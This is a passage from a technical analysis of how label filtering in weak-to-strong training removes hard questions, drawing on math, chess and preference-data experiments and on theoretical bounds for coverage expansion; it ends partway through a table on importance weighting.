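| Dataset | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
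| Ordinary rejection sampling | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| DART-Math | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

MetaMathQA had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest questions, those at Level 5. Tong and colleagues also describe this figure as a drop in the proportion of Level 5 questions, but it is the fraction of those questions that were lost. Level 5's share of the training examples also fell substantially. It was the largest of the five groups in the original data, so it must have made up more than 20% of the questions, but it accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions in MetaMathQA.

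The filter made no mistakes about which final answers were right. The shift arose because it could keep only the correct solutions that the model produced, and the model produced fewer of them on hard questions. If a model solves a question with probability $a$ and makes $M$ independent attempts, then

$$\text{expected number of solutions kept} = aM$$

$$\text{chance of keeping at least one} = 1 - (1-a)^M$$

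Suppose the model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. With ten attempts at each, the filter keeps an average of 9 solutions to the easy question and 0.5 to the hard one, and the hard question has a 40% chance of keeping at least one. With 100 attempts at each, that chance rises to 99%, so the hard question is rarely lost, but the filter keeps an average of 90 solutions to the easy question and 5 to the hard one, which is still a ratio of 18 to 1.

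Tong and colleagues report that the bias was less pronounced on GSM8K, where models can solve most of the questions. This follows from the formula, since if success rates range only from 80% to 95%, the easiest questions get about 1.2 times as many solutions as the hardest. Results from an easy dataset may therefore be misleading about how filtering will affect a harder one.

The researchers' remedy was to have the model make more attempts at hard questions. In one version, the model kept trying until it had 40 correct solutions to each question or reached a maximum number of attempts. A second version set higher targets for harder questions, and averaged 107 solutions per Level 5 question and 14 per Level 1 question. Each version produced nearly 600,000 solutions. The researchers estimated that, for sets of this size, getting roughly 90% of the questions to their targets would take about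 5 million attempts in the first version and more than 15 million in the second.

This remedy may overstate how many hard questions the model can solve. The filter checks only the final answer, so it can keep a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The risk is greatest for questions the model answers correctly only once in thousands of attempts, which may be little better than guessing.

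An engineer who has only weak labels can't use the method in this form, because it uses the correct answer to determine when to stop. If the engineer instead repeated a hard question until several solutions agreed, those solutions could all contain the same mistake.

### Agreement between annotators

Developers can filter preference data in a similar way, by keeping only the pairs of chatbot replies on which annotators agree. Preference pairs do not usually come with difficulty levels, so the shift is harder to measure, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose three annotators compare two replies independently and each picks the better one with probability $p$. A filter that requires all three to agree keeps a pair with probability

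$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

| Accuracy of each annotator | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

The filter keeps easy pairs at about three times the rate of pairs on which annotators are right only 60% of the time. In practice, annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If all three tend to favour the longer reply, they will agree more often on hard pairs. The shift toward easy pairs will then be smaller, but more of the labels the filter keeps on hard pairs will be wrong.

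Discarding a pair loses little when the two replies are equally good, but the filter also discards pairs in which only one annotator noticed a subtle bug.

Researchers face the same problem when they clean a benchmark. If they look up the correct answers and remove only mislabelled questions, they may remove few genuinely hard ones. Dropping the few mislabelled questions that Kordi and colleagues found in GSM8K would barely change its mix of easy and hard questions.

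Removing every test question that reviewers dispute could make the test much easier. If three reviewers independently judged two-option questions and each was right 60% of the time, requiring them all to agree would remove 72% of the questions, including many with correct answers. This could also hide the effects of filtering the training data on a student model, because the cleaned test would contain few of the hard questions where the student might have become worse.

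### Filters based on the student's performance

Supervisor confidence and annotator agreement both depend on whoever supplies the labels. In reinforcement learning, developers often choose questions by how well the student does on them. The student answers a question several times and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for each that does not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

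$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If two of eight answers are right, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so training has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore often skip such questions.

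Unlike a confidence filter, this rule removes cases at both ends of the scale. If the student solves a question with probability $s$, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - s^8 - (1-s)^8$$

The chance that the rule keeps a question is 99% when the student's success rate $s$ is 50% and 83% when $s$ is 20%, but only 8% when $s$ is 1% or 99%. The rule makes the training set harder if the student already solves most of the questions, and easier if the student fails most of them. The selection can also change during training. The rule will usually skip a question that the student solves 1% of the time at first, but may select it once the student's success rate reaches 20%.

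*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies both types of filter to problems written by a language model. A model trained for mathematical reasoning answers each problem several times, and the first filter drops the problem if fewer than half of the answers agree, which removes problems that are hard for this labelling model. The partly trained student then attempts the remaining problems, and the second filter removes those that are too hard or too easy for it by keeping only problems on which its accuracy falls within a set range, such as 25% to 75%.

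If the labels came from a weaker supervisor, the two filters together could remove most of the data. The first would keep mainly questions that the supervisor finds easy. A much stronger student would probably solve nearly all of these, so the second filter would drop them as too easy.

With weak labels, a student can also "fail" a question it answers correctly. If the supervisor's answer is wrong and the student gives the right answer every time, the student's measured accuracy is zero. A filter that drops questions with zero measured accuracy would remove the wrong label, but also a question that was hard for the supervisor and easy for the student.

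Rather than discarding the questions that a student fails, Liang and colleagues use them to find the student's weak areas. They select problems on which the student's accuracy stays below 50% throughout a first round of training and declines over time, then generate new problems from the same mathematical concepts. Topics with higher failure rates get more of the new problems. By contrast, Shi and colleagues' filter shrank the supervisor's weak topics.

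Shi and colleagues' remedy is to have the partly trained student relabel the discarded questions, then use a second filter to keep those on which its answers agree. Adding these questions back brought the mix of difficulties and topics close to that of the original set. This suggests that the student could answer many of the discarded questions consistently.

### The limits of human difficulty ratings

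MATH levels and chess ratings describe how hard a question is for people, but the questions that are hard for models are often different. A filter could therefore remove more of the questions that are hard for the supervisor than these ratings indicate.

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the questions that are easy for the supervisor and 10% of those that are hard for it. Suppose also that 30% of the questions people rate as easy, and 70% of those they rate as hard, are hard for the supervisor. The filter will then keep 66% of the questions people rate as easy and 34% of those they rate as hard. A researcher using human ratings would find that easy questions were about twice as likely to be kept as hard ones, even though questions that are easy for the supervisor are nine times as likely to be kept as those that are hard for it.

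The composition of a training set also doesn't show how many hard examples a student needs. MATH has about 7,500 training questions, and Level 5 is the largest of its five groups, so MetaMathQA must have kept solutions to more than 700 Level 5 questions even though it lost over half of them. That might be enough for a student that could already solve most such questions, but one still learning the methods might need every example available.

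## Whether students trained on filtered labels do worse on hard cases

The third premise is that a student trained without the removed cases does worse on hard ones. Testing it requires measuring the student's performance rather than examining the training set.

### The comparison that would settle it

A confidence filter leaves a smaller training set with a larger share of correct labels and fewer hard questions. Each of these changes can affect the student's accuracy, so comparing filtered with unfiltered training does not show which change caused a difference in accuracy.

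A researcher could isolate the effect of losing hard cases by training copies of one student on two sets with the same number of questions and the same proportion of correct labels but different shares of hard questions. The researcher would have to report accuracy at each difficulty level, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on hard questions falls. Suppose 70% of test questions are easy and the rest are hard. If filtering raises accuracy from 80% to 86% on the easy questions but lowers it from 30% to 24% on the hard ones, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 67.4%.

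The simplest way to make the two sets equally pure is to use correct labels in both. Comparing them then shows whether the student needs hard cases. Testing whether hard cases help when a weak supervisor labels them, often wrongly, requires a third set with the supervisor's own labels on the hard questions.

The table compares the main experiments with this standard. In each of them, the training sets differ in their share of hard questions.

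| Experiment | Same size | Same purity | Accuracy by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: stricter and stricter thresholds | no | no | no |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: random puzzles with an easier mix | yes | roughly | no |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: the filter's puzzles with correct labels | yes | yes | no |
| Tong and colleagues: more solutions to hard questions | yes | yes | only between benchmarks |

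### Stricter and stricter thresholds

Shi and colleagues trained a separate student at each confidence threshold, which is the share of the supervisor's ten answers that must agree. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training labels | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
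|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| Threshold 30% | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| Threshold 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| Threshold 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| Threshold 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| Threshold 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | – |
| Correct labels | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |
| *Supervisor's own accuracy* | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 11.4 |

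(The paper's text in places gives 18.2% for Llama's unfiltered MATH score and 34.0% for its best filtered one, but the reported PGRs match the figures in the table.)

In all four columns, the best threshold beat training on all the weak labels by 4.4 to 8.7 points. Even the strictest threshold was better than no filter on GSM8K, but on MATH it was worse than no filter for both students, and the Llama student scored below its supervisor.

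Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard questions and less common topics. The results fit that explanation, since strict filtering did damage only on MATH, the harder dataset. But strict filtering also leaves a much smaller training set when the supervisor is weak. The DeepSeek supervisor solved 11.4% of MATH test questions. If it did about as well on the 6,000 training questions, and nine in ten of the labels that passed the filter were correct, at most about 760 questions could have passed. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the most common of ten answers tends to be right more often than a single answer.

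The size of the drop also suggests that the Llama student got worse at easier questions as well as hard ones. Its score on the 500-question MATH test fell from 34.4% to 22.6%, which is 59 fewer correct answers. If a quarter of the questions were at the hardest level and the student had been solving 20% of those, it could have lost at most 25 correct answers at that level. The other 34 or more would have been lost on easier questions.

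On a test of 500 questions, a difference of a point or two between neighbouring thresholds means little, so Shi and colleagues retested some DeepSeek students on about 5,000 questions. Accuracy was 20.0% at a threshold of 30%, 17.6% at 40% and 16.8% at 50%, so the decline was not due to the first test's small size. However, the best filtered student no longer beat the student trained on correct labels, which scored 20.1%.

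The best threshold was 70% in three columns and 30% in the fourth. An engineer with only weak labels would not know which to choose. Choosing 70% would have left the DeepSeek student slightly worse at MATH than using no filter.

### How much a smaller set costs

The size of a training set can greatly affect how well a student solves chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a student with 4 billion parameters on different numbers of correctly labelled puzzles. It solved 4.0% of test puzzles after training on 5,000 puzzles and 28.4% after training on 10,000. Size mattered much less beyond that, with scores of 38.7% after 25,000 puzzles and 36.3% after 50,000.

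Filtering the set from 10,000 puzzles to 5,000 could therefore lower the student's score by more than 20 points even if the difficulty of the puzzles stayed the same, while filtering it from 50,000 to 25,000 might not lower the score. Part of the jump probably comes from learning to write moves in the required format, which the untrained models could not do.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a study of medical images, describes the trade-off between size and purity with a formula. The student learns from $n_g$ correct labels and $n_w$ weak ones, and its expected error is

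$$\alpha\,(n_g + \lambda n_w)^{-\beta} + \delta\,(1 + \gamma n_g)^{-\rho}$$

The first term is the error from having too little data. It shrinks as labels are added, with each weak label counting as $\lambda$ correct labels. The second term is the error from systematic mistakes of size $\delta$ in the weak labels, and it shrinks as the number of correct labels grows. The remaining letters are constants. Filtering reduces the number of weak labels, $n_w$, which increases the first term, but it also reduces $\delta$, which decreases the second.

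In the experiment, BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image-and-text model, labelled images of tissue samples. A confidence filter kept about 51% of the labels and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. When the student also had 20 or fewer correct labels, filtering lowered its AUROC slightly, by 0.005 to 0.007. With 50 or more, filtering raised it by 0.01 to 0.03. The formula accounts for both results without including difficulty, so a loss of accuracy after filtering is not by itself evidence that the student missed the hard cases.

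Theory does give a reason to expect that missing cases matter. Shi and colleagues draw on a mathematical result that divides cases into those the supervisor labels (covered) and those it does not (uncovered). If a share $\alpha$ of the labels on covered cases is wrong, the limit on the student's error on uncovered cases has two parts. The first is the student's tendency to answer similar cases differently, multiplied by

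$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}$$

Filtering helps by lowering this multiplier, which falls from 1.75 to 1.06 when the share of wrong labels drops from 30% to 5%. The second part grows when fewer uncovered cases resemble correctly labelled ones. A strict filter moves hard cases into the uncovered group and may leave few covered cases that resemble them. But the result is only an upper limit on the error, so if the limit rises, the student could do worse on hard cases but won't necessarily.

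### Returning the discarded questions

If the discarded questions are valuable, putting them back with better labels should help. Shi and colleagues tested this in the second stage of their method. They trained a fresh copy of the student on a set that also included the discarded questions that the first-stage student had answered consistently.

The best second-stage students beat the best first-stage students by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Gains were larger where the first filter had been too strict. The DeepSeek student with a first threshold of 50% improved from 17.6% to 20.6% on MATH, and by up to 3.7 points on the larger test.

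Whether the second stage helped depended on the thresholds, however. Shi and colleagues report results for 60 combinations of a first and second threshold, 40 of which beat the first stage alone. Every combination helped the Llama student on GSM8K, but only 4 of 15 helped it on MATH. This fits poorly with the explanation based on lost hard questions, which predicts the most benefit on MATH, the harder dataset. Perhaps too many of the student's new labels on the discarded MATH questions were wrong.

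The gains show that discarded questions can be useful once they have better labels, but not that their difficulty made them useful, since the second stage also enlarges the training set. Adding the same number of new easy questions might have helped as much. The gains also came from labels that a stronger model supplied and a second filter checked, so the supervisor's original labels might not have helped.

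### Equal-sized sets of chess puzzles

In their main chess experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave every student 50,000 puzzles so that the training sets would not differ in size. Their trained network tended to select puzzles with low difficulty ratings. To test whether this easier mix explained the network's success, they drew a second set at random with the same proportion of puzzles from each rating band, and kept the supervisor's labels. In another test, they replaced the supervisor's moves in the network's selection with the correct ones.

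The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. The supervisor is Qwen3-0.6B.

| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Easier mix, weak labels | Network's selection, weak labels | Network's selection, correct labels | Ordinary puzzles, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
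| 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

With weak labels, the easier mix raised the accuracy of the two smaller students by 2.7 points each, but lowered it by 1.0 point for the 8B student and 2.2 points for the 14B student. This may be because larger students can learn from puzzles that are too hard for smaller students to learn much from.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues say the random and easier sets had comparable purity, but give no figure. A supervisor is usually right more often on easier puzzles, so the easier set probably had slightly more correct labels. If so, better labels may explain part of the smaller students' gain, and the larger students did worse despite the better labels.

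The network's own selection had the same easy mix, yet it beat random selection at every size. The ratings reflect difficulty for people, so two sets with the same ratings can contain very different puzzles. Within each rating band, the supervisor gets most of the randomly selected puzzles wrong and most of the network's selections right. For example, if a familiar checkmate and a quiet move with several tempting alternatives have the same rating, the supervisor is more likely to find the checkmate, and the network is more likely to select it.

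The easier ratings seem to have lowered the 14B student's score by about 2 points, while better labels and a better choice of puzzles within each band raised it by about 8. Some of this gain must come from the choice of puzzles, because the student still scored 43.6% on the network's selection and 39.9% on ordinary puzzles when both sets had correct labels. The selected puzzles may help because they teach the same few patterns repeatedly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that puzzles in the network's selection would change the student in more similar ways than puzzles in the other sets would.

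The training sets in the last two columns are equal in size and purity, so comparing them is close to a direct test of whether losing hard puzzles hurts students. The 1.7B and 14B students did better with the network's easier selection and the 4B and 8B students did worse, so losing hard puzzles did not consistently lower overall accuracy. But the scores are not divided by rating, so the 14B student could have gained on easy puzzles and lost on hard ones. The two sets also differ in more than difficulty. A cleaner test would compare the random puzzles with the randomly drawn easier mix, using correct labels for both.

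Results from another supervisor, OLMo2-1B, fit the third premise better. The model solved 28.5% of test puzzles, and about 93% of the labels the network selected from it were correct.

| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Network's selection, weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

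The two larger OLMo students scored 12 to 13 points lower than they did with correct labels, although only about 7% of their labels were wrong. The 8B and 14B Qwen students, with about 5% of their labels wrong, did better with the network's selection than with correct labels. A shortage of hard puzzles could explain the OLMo gap. The larger OLMo students learned much more from correct labels than the Qwen students did, so the missing puzzles may have hurt them more. They could also have copied a pattern in the few wrong labels. Replacing those labels with correct moves, as the researchers did for the Qwen selection, would show which explanation is right.

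Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested students on the AIME, where nearly every question is hard for models of this size. They trained the students with reinforcement learning on Omni-MATH problems, and the weak labels came from Qwen3-1.7B. The 4B student solved 10.9% of the AIME questions before training, 19.6% after training on unfiltered weak labels, 22.0% after training on the network's selection, and 22.9% after training on correct labels. For the 8B student, the figures were 18.9%, 26.0%, 26.6% and 27.4%.

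Most of the problems the network selected were easy, so a student can improve on hard questions after training on a mostly easy filtered set. But the researchers had weighted the unfiltered problems by the model's accuracy at each difficulty level, which probably made them easier than a random sample too. The result therefore probably reflects the benefit of more accurate labels more than the harm from an easier mix. The gains of Qwen models are also hard to interpret because these models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness.

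### More solutions to hard questions

Tong and colleagues instead weighted a training set towards hard questions and compared it with a set of the same size from ordinary rejection sampling. The table shows how accuracy changed when a student trained on the weighted set rather than the ordinary one. OlympiadBench contains problems from mathematical olympiads.

| Student | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | OlympiadBench (hardest) |
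|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 82.3 → 81.1 | 38.7 → 45.5 | 8.7 → 14.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 81.7 → 81.1 | 39.7 → 46.6 | 9.3 → 14.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 88.2 → 86.8 | 53.0 → 53.6 | 19.1 → 21.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.3 → 89.6 | 53.1 → 56.1 | 19.3 → 20.0 |

This is the best evidence for the third premise. With size and purity held nearly constant, all four students did better on the harder benchmarks when trained on more solutions to hard questions, and slightly worse on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. The loss on GSM8K may simply be because the weighted set had only about 8 solutions per GSM8K question, compared with 107 per Level 5 MATH question.

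The benefit was much smaller for the two students that were already good at mathematics. DeepSeekMath-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, scored over 50% on MATH after a few thousand examples. Expanding its training set to nearly a million examples added about 3 points, compared with more than 20 for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. A student that already has the necessary skills seems to lose little when hard examples are scarce.

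Llama3-8B improved on all seven MATH topics, by between 4.6 and 10.9 points. Algebra, its best topic with ordinary training at 59.6%, improved by 7.7 points, and intermediate algebra, its worst at 20.4%, improved by 5.7. Practice on hard questions therefore helped even on the student's strongest topic, perhaps because solutions to hard questions also use skills that easier ones require.

Tong and colleagues also added at least one solution for every hard question that ordinary sampling had missed, but this made little difference to accuracy on MATH. When a small training set weighted towards hard questions had left out some easy ones, however, adding one solution for each missing question raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points. A student may need only one example of an easy question but many of a hard one. If so, a filter could do harm even when it keeps a few hard cases of every kind.

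The experiment does not show that an engineer with weak labels should stop filtering. The solutions came from a model that specialised in mathematics, and the researchers checked each one against the correct answer. The student's gain from hard questions with correct labels is therefore an upper estimate of what it could gain from the same questions with a weak supervisor's labels.

### A wrong label or none

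Defenders of filtering can grant that hard cases are useful and still reply that a wrong label on a hard case is worse than no label. Suppose each correct label improves the student by an amount $b$, each wrong label harms it by $h$, and the supervisor is right on a share $a$ of some group of cases. Keeping the group helps only if $ab$ is greater than $(1-a)h$, which means

$$a > \frac{h}{b + h}$$

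If a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good, training on a supervisor's labels helps only when more than half of them are correct. If a wrong label does a quarter as much harm, the threshold falls to 20%. In the two hardest Omni-MATH bands, only about 10 of the 51 labels that Uzunoğlu and colleagues' network marked as reliable were correct, so keeping them would make sense only if a wrong label did less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one did good.

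The harm from wrong labels varies widely between experiments, and on chess it seems to be small. If Qwen3-0.6B was right about as often on the training puzzles as on the test puzzles, about 93% of the randomly chosen labels were wrong. Yet the 14B student trained on them solved 38.1% of test puzzles, against 39.9% with correct labels. A wrong move is still usually legal and plausible, so it can teach the student the format and something about the game.

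When Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested eight students on five question-answering benchmarks, training on randomly chosen weak labels also beat no training in 39 of the 40 cases. Some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the questions.

The exception was OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where OLMo2-13B's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 54.2% after training. Its supervisor scored only 33.4%. But the supervisor had the same score on ARC-Challenge, also a set of science questions, and there the student improved from 70.2% to 72.6%. The supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether its labels do harm. OpenBookQA has several times as many training questions, so the student probably saw more wrong labels, and the errors may have followed a pattern that was easier to learn. With the trained network's selection, the student reached 78.8% on OpenBookQA.

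In another experiment, Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics. The student trained on 500 problems from MATH.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Weak labels, no filter | 43.0% |
| Labels with the highest output probability | 41.3% |
| Labels with the highest stated confidence | 44.2% |
| Labels the trained network selected | 51.1% |
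| Correct labels | 51.7% |

Here, training on weak labels was worse than using none, and neither type of confidence filter solved the problem. Training on labels selected by the network's filter worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. These results give good reason to filter with a reliable score, but little reason to filter by confidence.

These comparisons cover whole training sets, so they do not isolate the hard cases. A result from Shi and colleagues comes closer, because their first filter mostly discards questions that are hard for the supervisor. They returned all of these questions to the Llama student's GSM8K training set with the student's own answers, without a second filter. Compared with leaving the questions out, accuracy was unchanged at one threshold and fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points at the other three. When a second filter removed the uncertain answers, accuracy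 rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Noisy labels on the discarded questions were slightly worse than no labels, although the differences are small for a test of 1,319 questions. The supervisor's own labels on these questions would probably have been even noisier.

Removing doubtful labels does not always help, even when it removes no cases. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) tested this on images that can each have several labels, keeping every image but leaving the least reliable labels out of training. The student did no better than with all the labels. However, the researchers ran each test only once, and the result applies only to their scoring rule, the most effective of several they had tried.

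Some hard cases might do harm even with correct labels. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues this about preference data. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse replies. They counted a pair as difficult if a model trained without it had a high error on it. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs and training sets. Leaving out the most difficult pairs produced a better chatbot than including them. The researchers conclude that these pairs exceeded the model's capacity.

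The improvement could also come from removing mislabelled pairs. A model that has learned which replies people prefer will have a high error on a pair with the wrong reply marked as better, so a filter based on this error probably removes mislabelled pairs along with difficult ones. The result is also about cases that are hard for the student. In weak-to-strong training, many cases that are too hard for the supervisor are well within the student's capacity, so this result would not be a reason to drop them.

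The engineer can also keep a case and change its label. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. Every question stays in the training set, so the mix of easy and hard questions doesn't change.

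With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor and Qwen-14B as student, the method improved on training with all the weak labels, raising accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ (science questions), from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA (reading comprehension). Training on correct labels gave 93.4%, 89.9% and 89.7%. The method needs correct labels from another dataset to train the student to make predictions about itself. It helps most directly with questions that are hard for the supervisor and easy for the student. When a question is hard for both, the student still trains mainly on the supervisor's label, which is most likely to be wrong on such questions.

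## Whether training on easy cases teaches hard ones

Losing hard cases does little damage if the student can learn the same skill from easy ones. Someone who has learned to add three-digit numbers can usually add ten-digit numbers without practising on them. Researchers use the term "easy-to-hard generalization" for improvement on hard cases after training only on easy ones. If it is strong and common, the third premise fails, and an engineer can discard uncertain labels without worrying much about which cases are lost.

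### How a student can learn about unlabelled cases

Shi and colleagues explained their filtering results with a theorem from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). The theorem gives conditions under which a student trained only on the labelled cases will also do well on the unlabelled ones, an effect Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion.

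The argument depends on the student giving similar answers to similar cases. Suppose the student gets an unlabelled case wrong and gives the same wrong answer to the labelled cases that resemble it. If the labels on those cases are correct, the student's answers differ from them. A student that fits its training labels well has few such differences, so it can't be making many mistakes on the unlabelled cases. This works only if the unlabelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

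To put this in symbols, take only the cases that share one correct answer, such as all the favourable film reviews. Let $S$ be the labelled cases, $S_{\text{good}}$ the ones with correct labels, $T$ the unlabelled cases, and $\alpha$ the share of labels in $S$ that are wrong. For any group $U$ of cases, $N(U)$ is the set of their neighbours, meaning cases similar enough that the student ought to treat them alike, such as paraphrases. The theorem requires that for every group $U$ of unlabelled cases that the student might get wrong, if it makes up more than a share $q$ of $T$,

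$$P(N(U) \mid S_{\text{good}}) > c\,P(U \mid T)$$

This condition is called expansion, and $c$ measures how well the labelled cases connect to the unlabelled ones. If $c$ is 0.5 and a group contains 20% of the unlabelled cases, its neighbours must include at least 10% of the correctly labelled ones.

Now suppose the student gets a share $u$ of the unlabelled cases wrong and gives their neighbours the same wrong answers. It then disagrees with at least a share $cu$ of the correct labels. Correct labels make up $1-\alpha$ of all the labels, so if $d$ is the share of all labels that the student disagrees with, $d$ must be at least $c(1-\alpha)u$. Rearranging gives the bound:

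$$\text{error on } T \le \rho + \max\left(q,\ \frac{d}{c(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of unlabelled cases to which the student gives a different answer than it gives to at least one neighbour. It appears because the argument doesn't apply to those cases. The $q$ appears because groups smaller than $q$ are exempt from the expansion condition, so the student might get every case in one of them wrong.

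Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 9% of all the labels, $\rho$ is 5% and $q$ is negligible. The student's error on unlabelled cases is then at most 25% if $c$ is 0.5, but if $c$ is 0.1 the upper bound rises to 105%, which guarantees nothing.

Filtering can change both $d/(1-\alpha)$ and $c$. Suppose the student gives the right answer to every labelled case, so that it disagrees only with the wrong labels and $d$ equals $\alpha$. If filtering cuts the share of wrong labels from 30% to 5%, then $d/(1-\alpha)$ falls from 0.43 to 0.05, a factor of about eight. The bound therefore improves unless filtering also cuts $c$ to less than about an eighth of its old value. A moderate loss of hard cases would not reduce $c$ that much, but a filter that leaves some hard cases with almost no labelled neighbours could.

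Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound:

$$\text{error on } T \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho + \max\left(q,\ \frac{d - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right)$$

It requires that the unlabelled cases the student gets right also have enough neighbours with wrong labels. The student then corrects some of those labels. These corrections account for part of its disagreement $d$, so less of $d$ can come from mistakes. In the example with $c$ at 0.5, the limit falls from 25% to about 16%.

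### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues checked the theory on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. It abstained on all other reviews. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. Neighbours were paraphrases that a language model produced. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

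| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels ($\alpha$) | 33% | 11% |
| Student disagrees with label ($d$) | 29% | 12% |
| Connection to correct labels ($c$) | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Tighter bound on error without labels | 33% | 37% |
| Actual error without labels | 29% | 16% |

The student did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word. The simpler bound would have been of little use here, because it comes to 58% for positive reviews and 84% for negative ones, using the same figures and ignoring $\rho$.

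These results are encouraging for filtering, but a review without the word "incredible" is not necessarily hard, so the rule left out reviews of every difficulty. A confidence filter leaves out mainly hard cases, which may have fewer labelled neighbours. The values of $c$ are also estimated from the mistakes of a limited number of trained students, so some other group of reviews could be less well connected.

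Whether training on easy cases teaches hard ones depends on the student model as well as the data. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could fit every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing about reviews containing neither word. SentenceBERT avoids this because it already represents reviews with similar meanings in similar ways.

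### How a strict filter can remove the neighbours

The diagram shows eight valid proofs, with lines joining neighbours. A to D are short algebraic proofs that the supervisor finds easy. E to H are proofs by induction; the supervisor finds E and F fairly hard and G and H very hard.

```
A --- B        E --- F
|     |        |     |
C --- D        G --- H
```

A student model decides whether each proof is valid. We assume that it always gives neighbouring proofs the same answer, that it fits every training label, and that every label a filter keeps is correct.

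| Proofs that keep their labels | Unlabelled proofs | $c$ | Unlabelled proofs the student could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | G, H | 1/3 | none |
| A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | 0 | all four |
| C, D, E, F | A, B, G, H | 1 | none |

A lenient filter removes only G and H. The student has learned that E and F are valid, so it must also accept G and H. A strict filter also removes E and F, which leaves no labelled case connected to the induction proofs, so the student could reject all four and still fit its training labels perfectly.

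The last row also keeps four labels, but drops two easy proofs instead of E and F. The student then gets everything right, so the strict filter's problem is which labels it removes rather than how many. Correct labels on E and F alone would restore the guarantee for G and H.

The theorem rules out failure only when the connections exist, but the student could still succeed when the expansion value is zero. It might have learned how induction works in its original training, and so could judge those proofs correctly without any labels.

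### Why reweighting cannot replace missing cases

An engineer might try to compensate for lost hard cases with importance weighting, which gives the remaining ones more weight in training. If the filter keeps a share $r$ of the cases at some difficulty level, giving each kept case a weight of $1/r$ restores that level's original influence.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard cases and the filter keeps 900 of the easy ones. The next table shows the weights for different numbers of hard cases. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted set does:

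$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

| Hard cases kept | Weight on each easy case | Weight on each hard case | Total kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 2 | 1,400 | 1,286 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 100 | 910 | 40 |
| 0 | 1.1 | undefined | 900 | – |

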